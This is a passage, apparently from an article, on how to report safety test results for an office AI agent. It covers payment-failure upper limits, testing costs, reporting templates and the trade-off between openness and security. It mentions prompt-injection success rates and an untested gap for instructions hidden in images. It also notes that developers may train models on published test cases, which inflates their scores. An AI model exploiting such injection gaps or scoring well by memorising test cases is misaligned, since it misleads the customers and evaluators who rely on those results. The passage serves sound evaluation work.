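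If there is room for only one line, the company could keep the essentials by writing "No wrong payments in 51 runs of four scenarios; the true rate could be up to 15%." It could add advice, such as having a person approve each payment for now, but it should keep the advice separate from the result because the advice depends on what a wrong payment would cost.

### What full reporting costs

Most of the extra work is in testing rather than writing the report. To bring the upper limit for payment failures below 1%, the developer would need to run the agent once on each of 299 different invoices with no failures. At 10 cents a run, this would cost about $30 in computation. If each invoice took an hour to write and check, preparing them all would take almost 300 hours.

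AISI has released an open-source tool called optstop that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Users of such a method need to choose the measure of uncertainty carefully, because the ordinary standard error is zero after any number of runs without a failure. A rule based on it would stop testing payments almost immediately, even though the developer knows least about them.

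A more reasonable objection is that the report would be too long. Kaur's template has 22 fields for each kind of harm and each model. For the office agent's four hazards, that is 88 entries, and few customers would read them. Kaur argues that developers already have all the necessary data. They do have the counts, but the template also requires the rates at which a known unsafe model and an acceptable one fail the test, and measuring both takes extra experiments. A practical compromise is to put the counts, limits and main gaps in the summary and everything else in a separate file, with unmeasured fields marked "not measured".

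Openness can also help attackers. Knowing that 2 of 1,000 injections worked tells them little they wouldn't have guessed, but seeing the successful prompts or learning that nobody tested instructions inside images would help them much more. The International Network also points out that developers may train later models on published test cases, deliberately or by accident, inflating their scores. Yet outsiders can't check a scorer without transcripts, and researchers at Princeton University consider releasing transcripts a precondition for meaningful safety evaluation of agents.

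An article in Eurasia Review suggests reporting incidents in two forms, with confidential technical reports for regulators and affected operators and a summary for everyone else. This division would also suit test results. For the office agent, the public version could contain all the counts and limits and describe the gap in general terms, as "some kinds of hidden instruction". Outside testers would get the prompts and transcripts. Customers who let the agent read strangers' mail should still learn about the gap, because they would bear the damage.

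Finally, the 15% limit for payments is less exact than it looks, because it rests on a correlation borrowed from another hazard. If ρ were 0.1, the limit would be 9%, and if it were 0.7, the limit would be 32%. Allowing for a scorer that misses a few real failures, even though it caught all 20 planted ones, would raise the 15% to about 22%. Writing "14.9%" would therefore be falsely precise, but leaving the limit out would be worse, since the only number left would be 0%. The developer can write "roughly 15%", state the assumed correlation, and give the range from 9% to 32% in the separate file.
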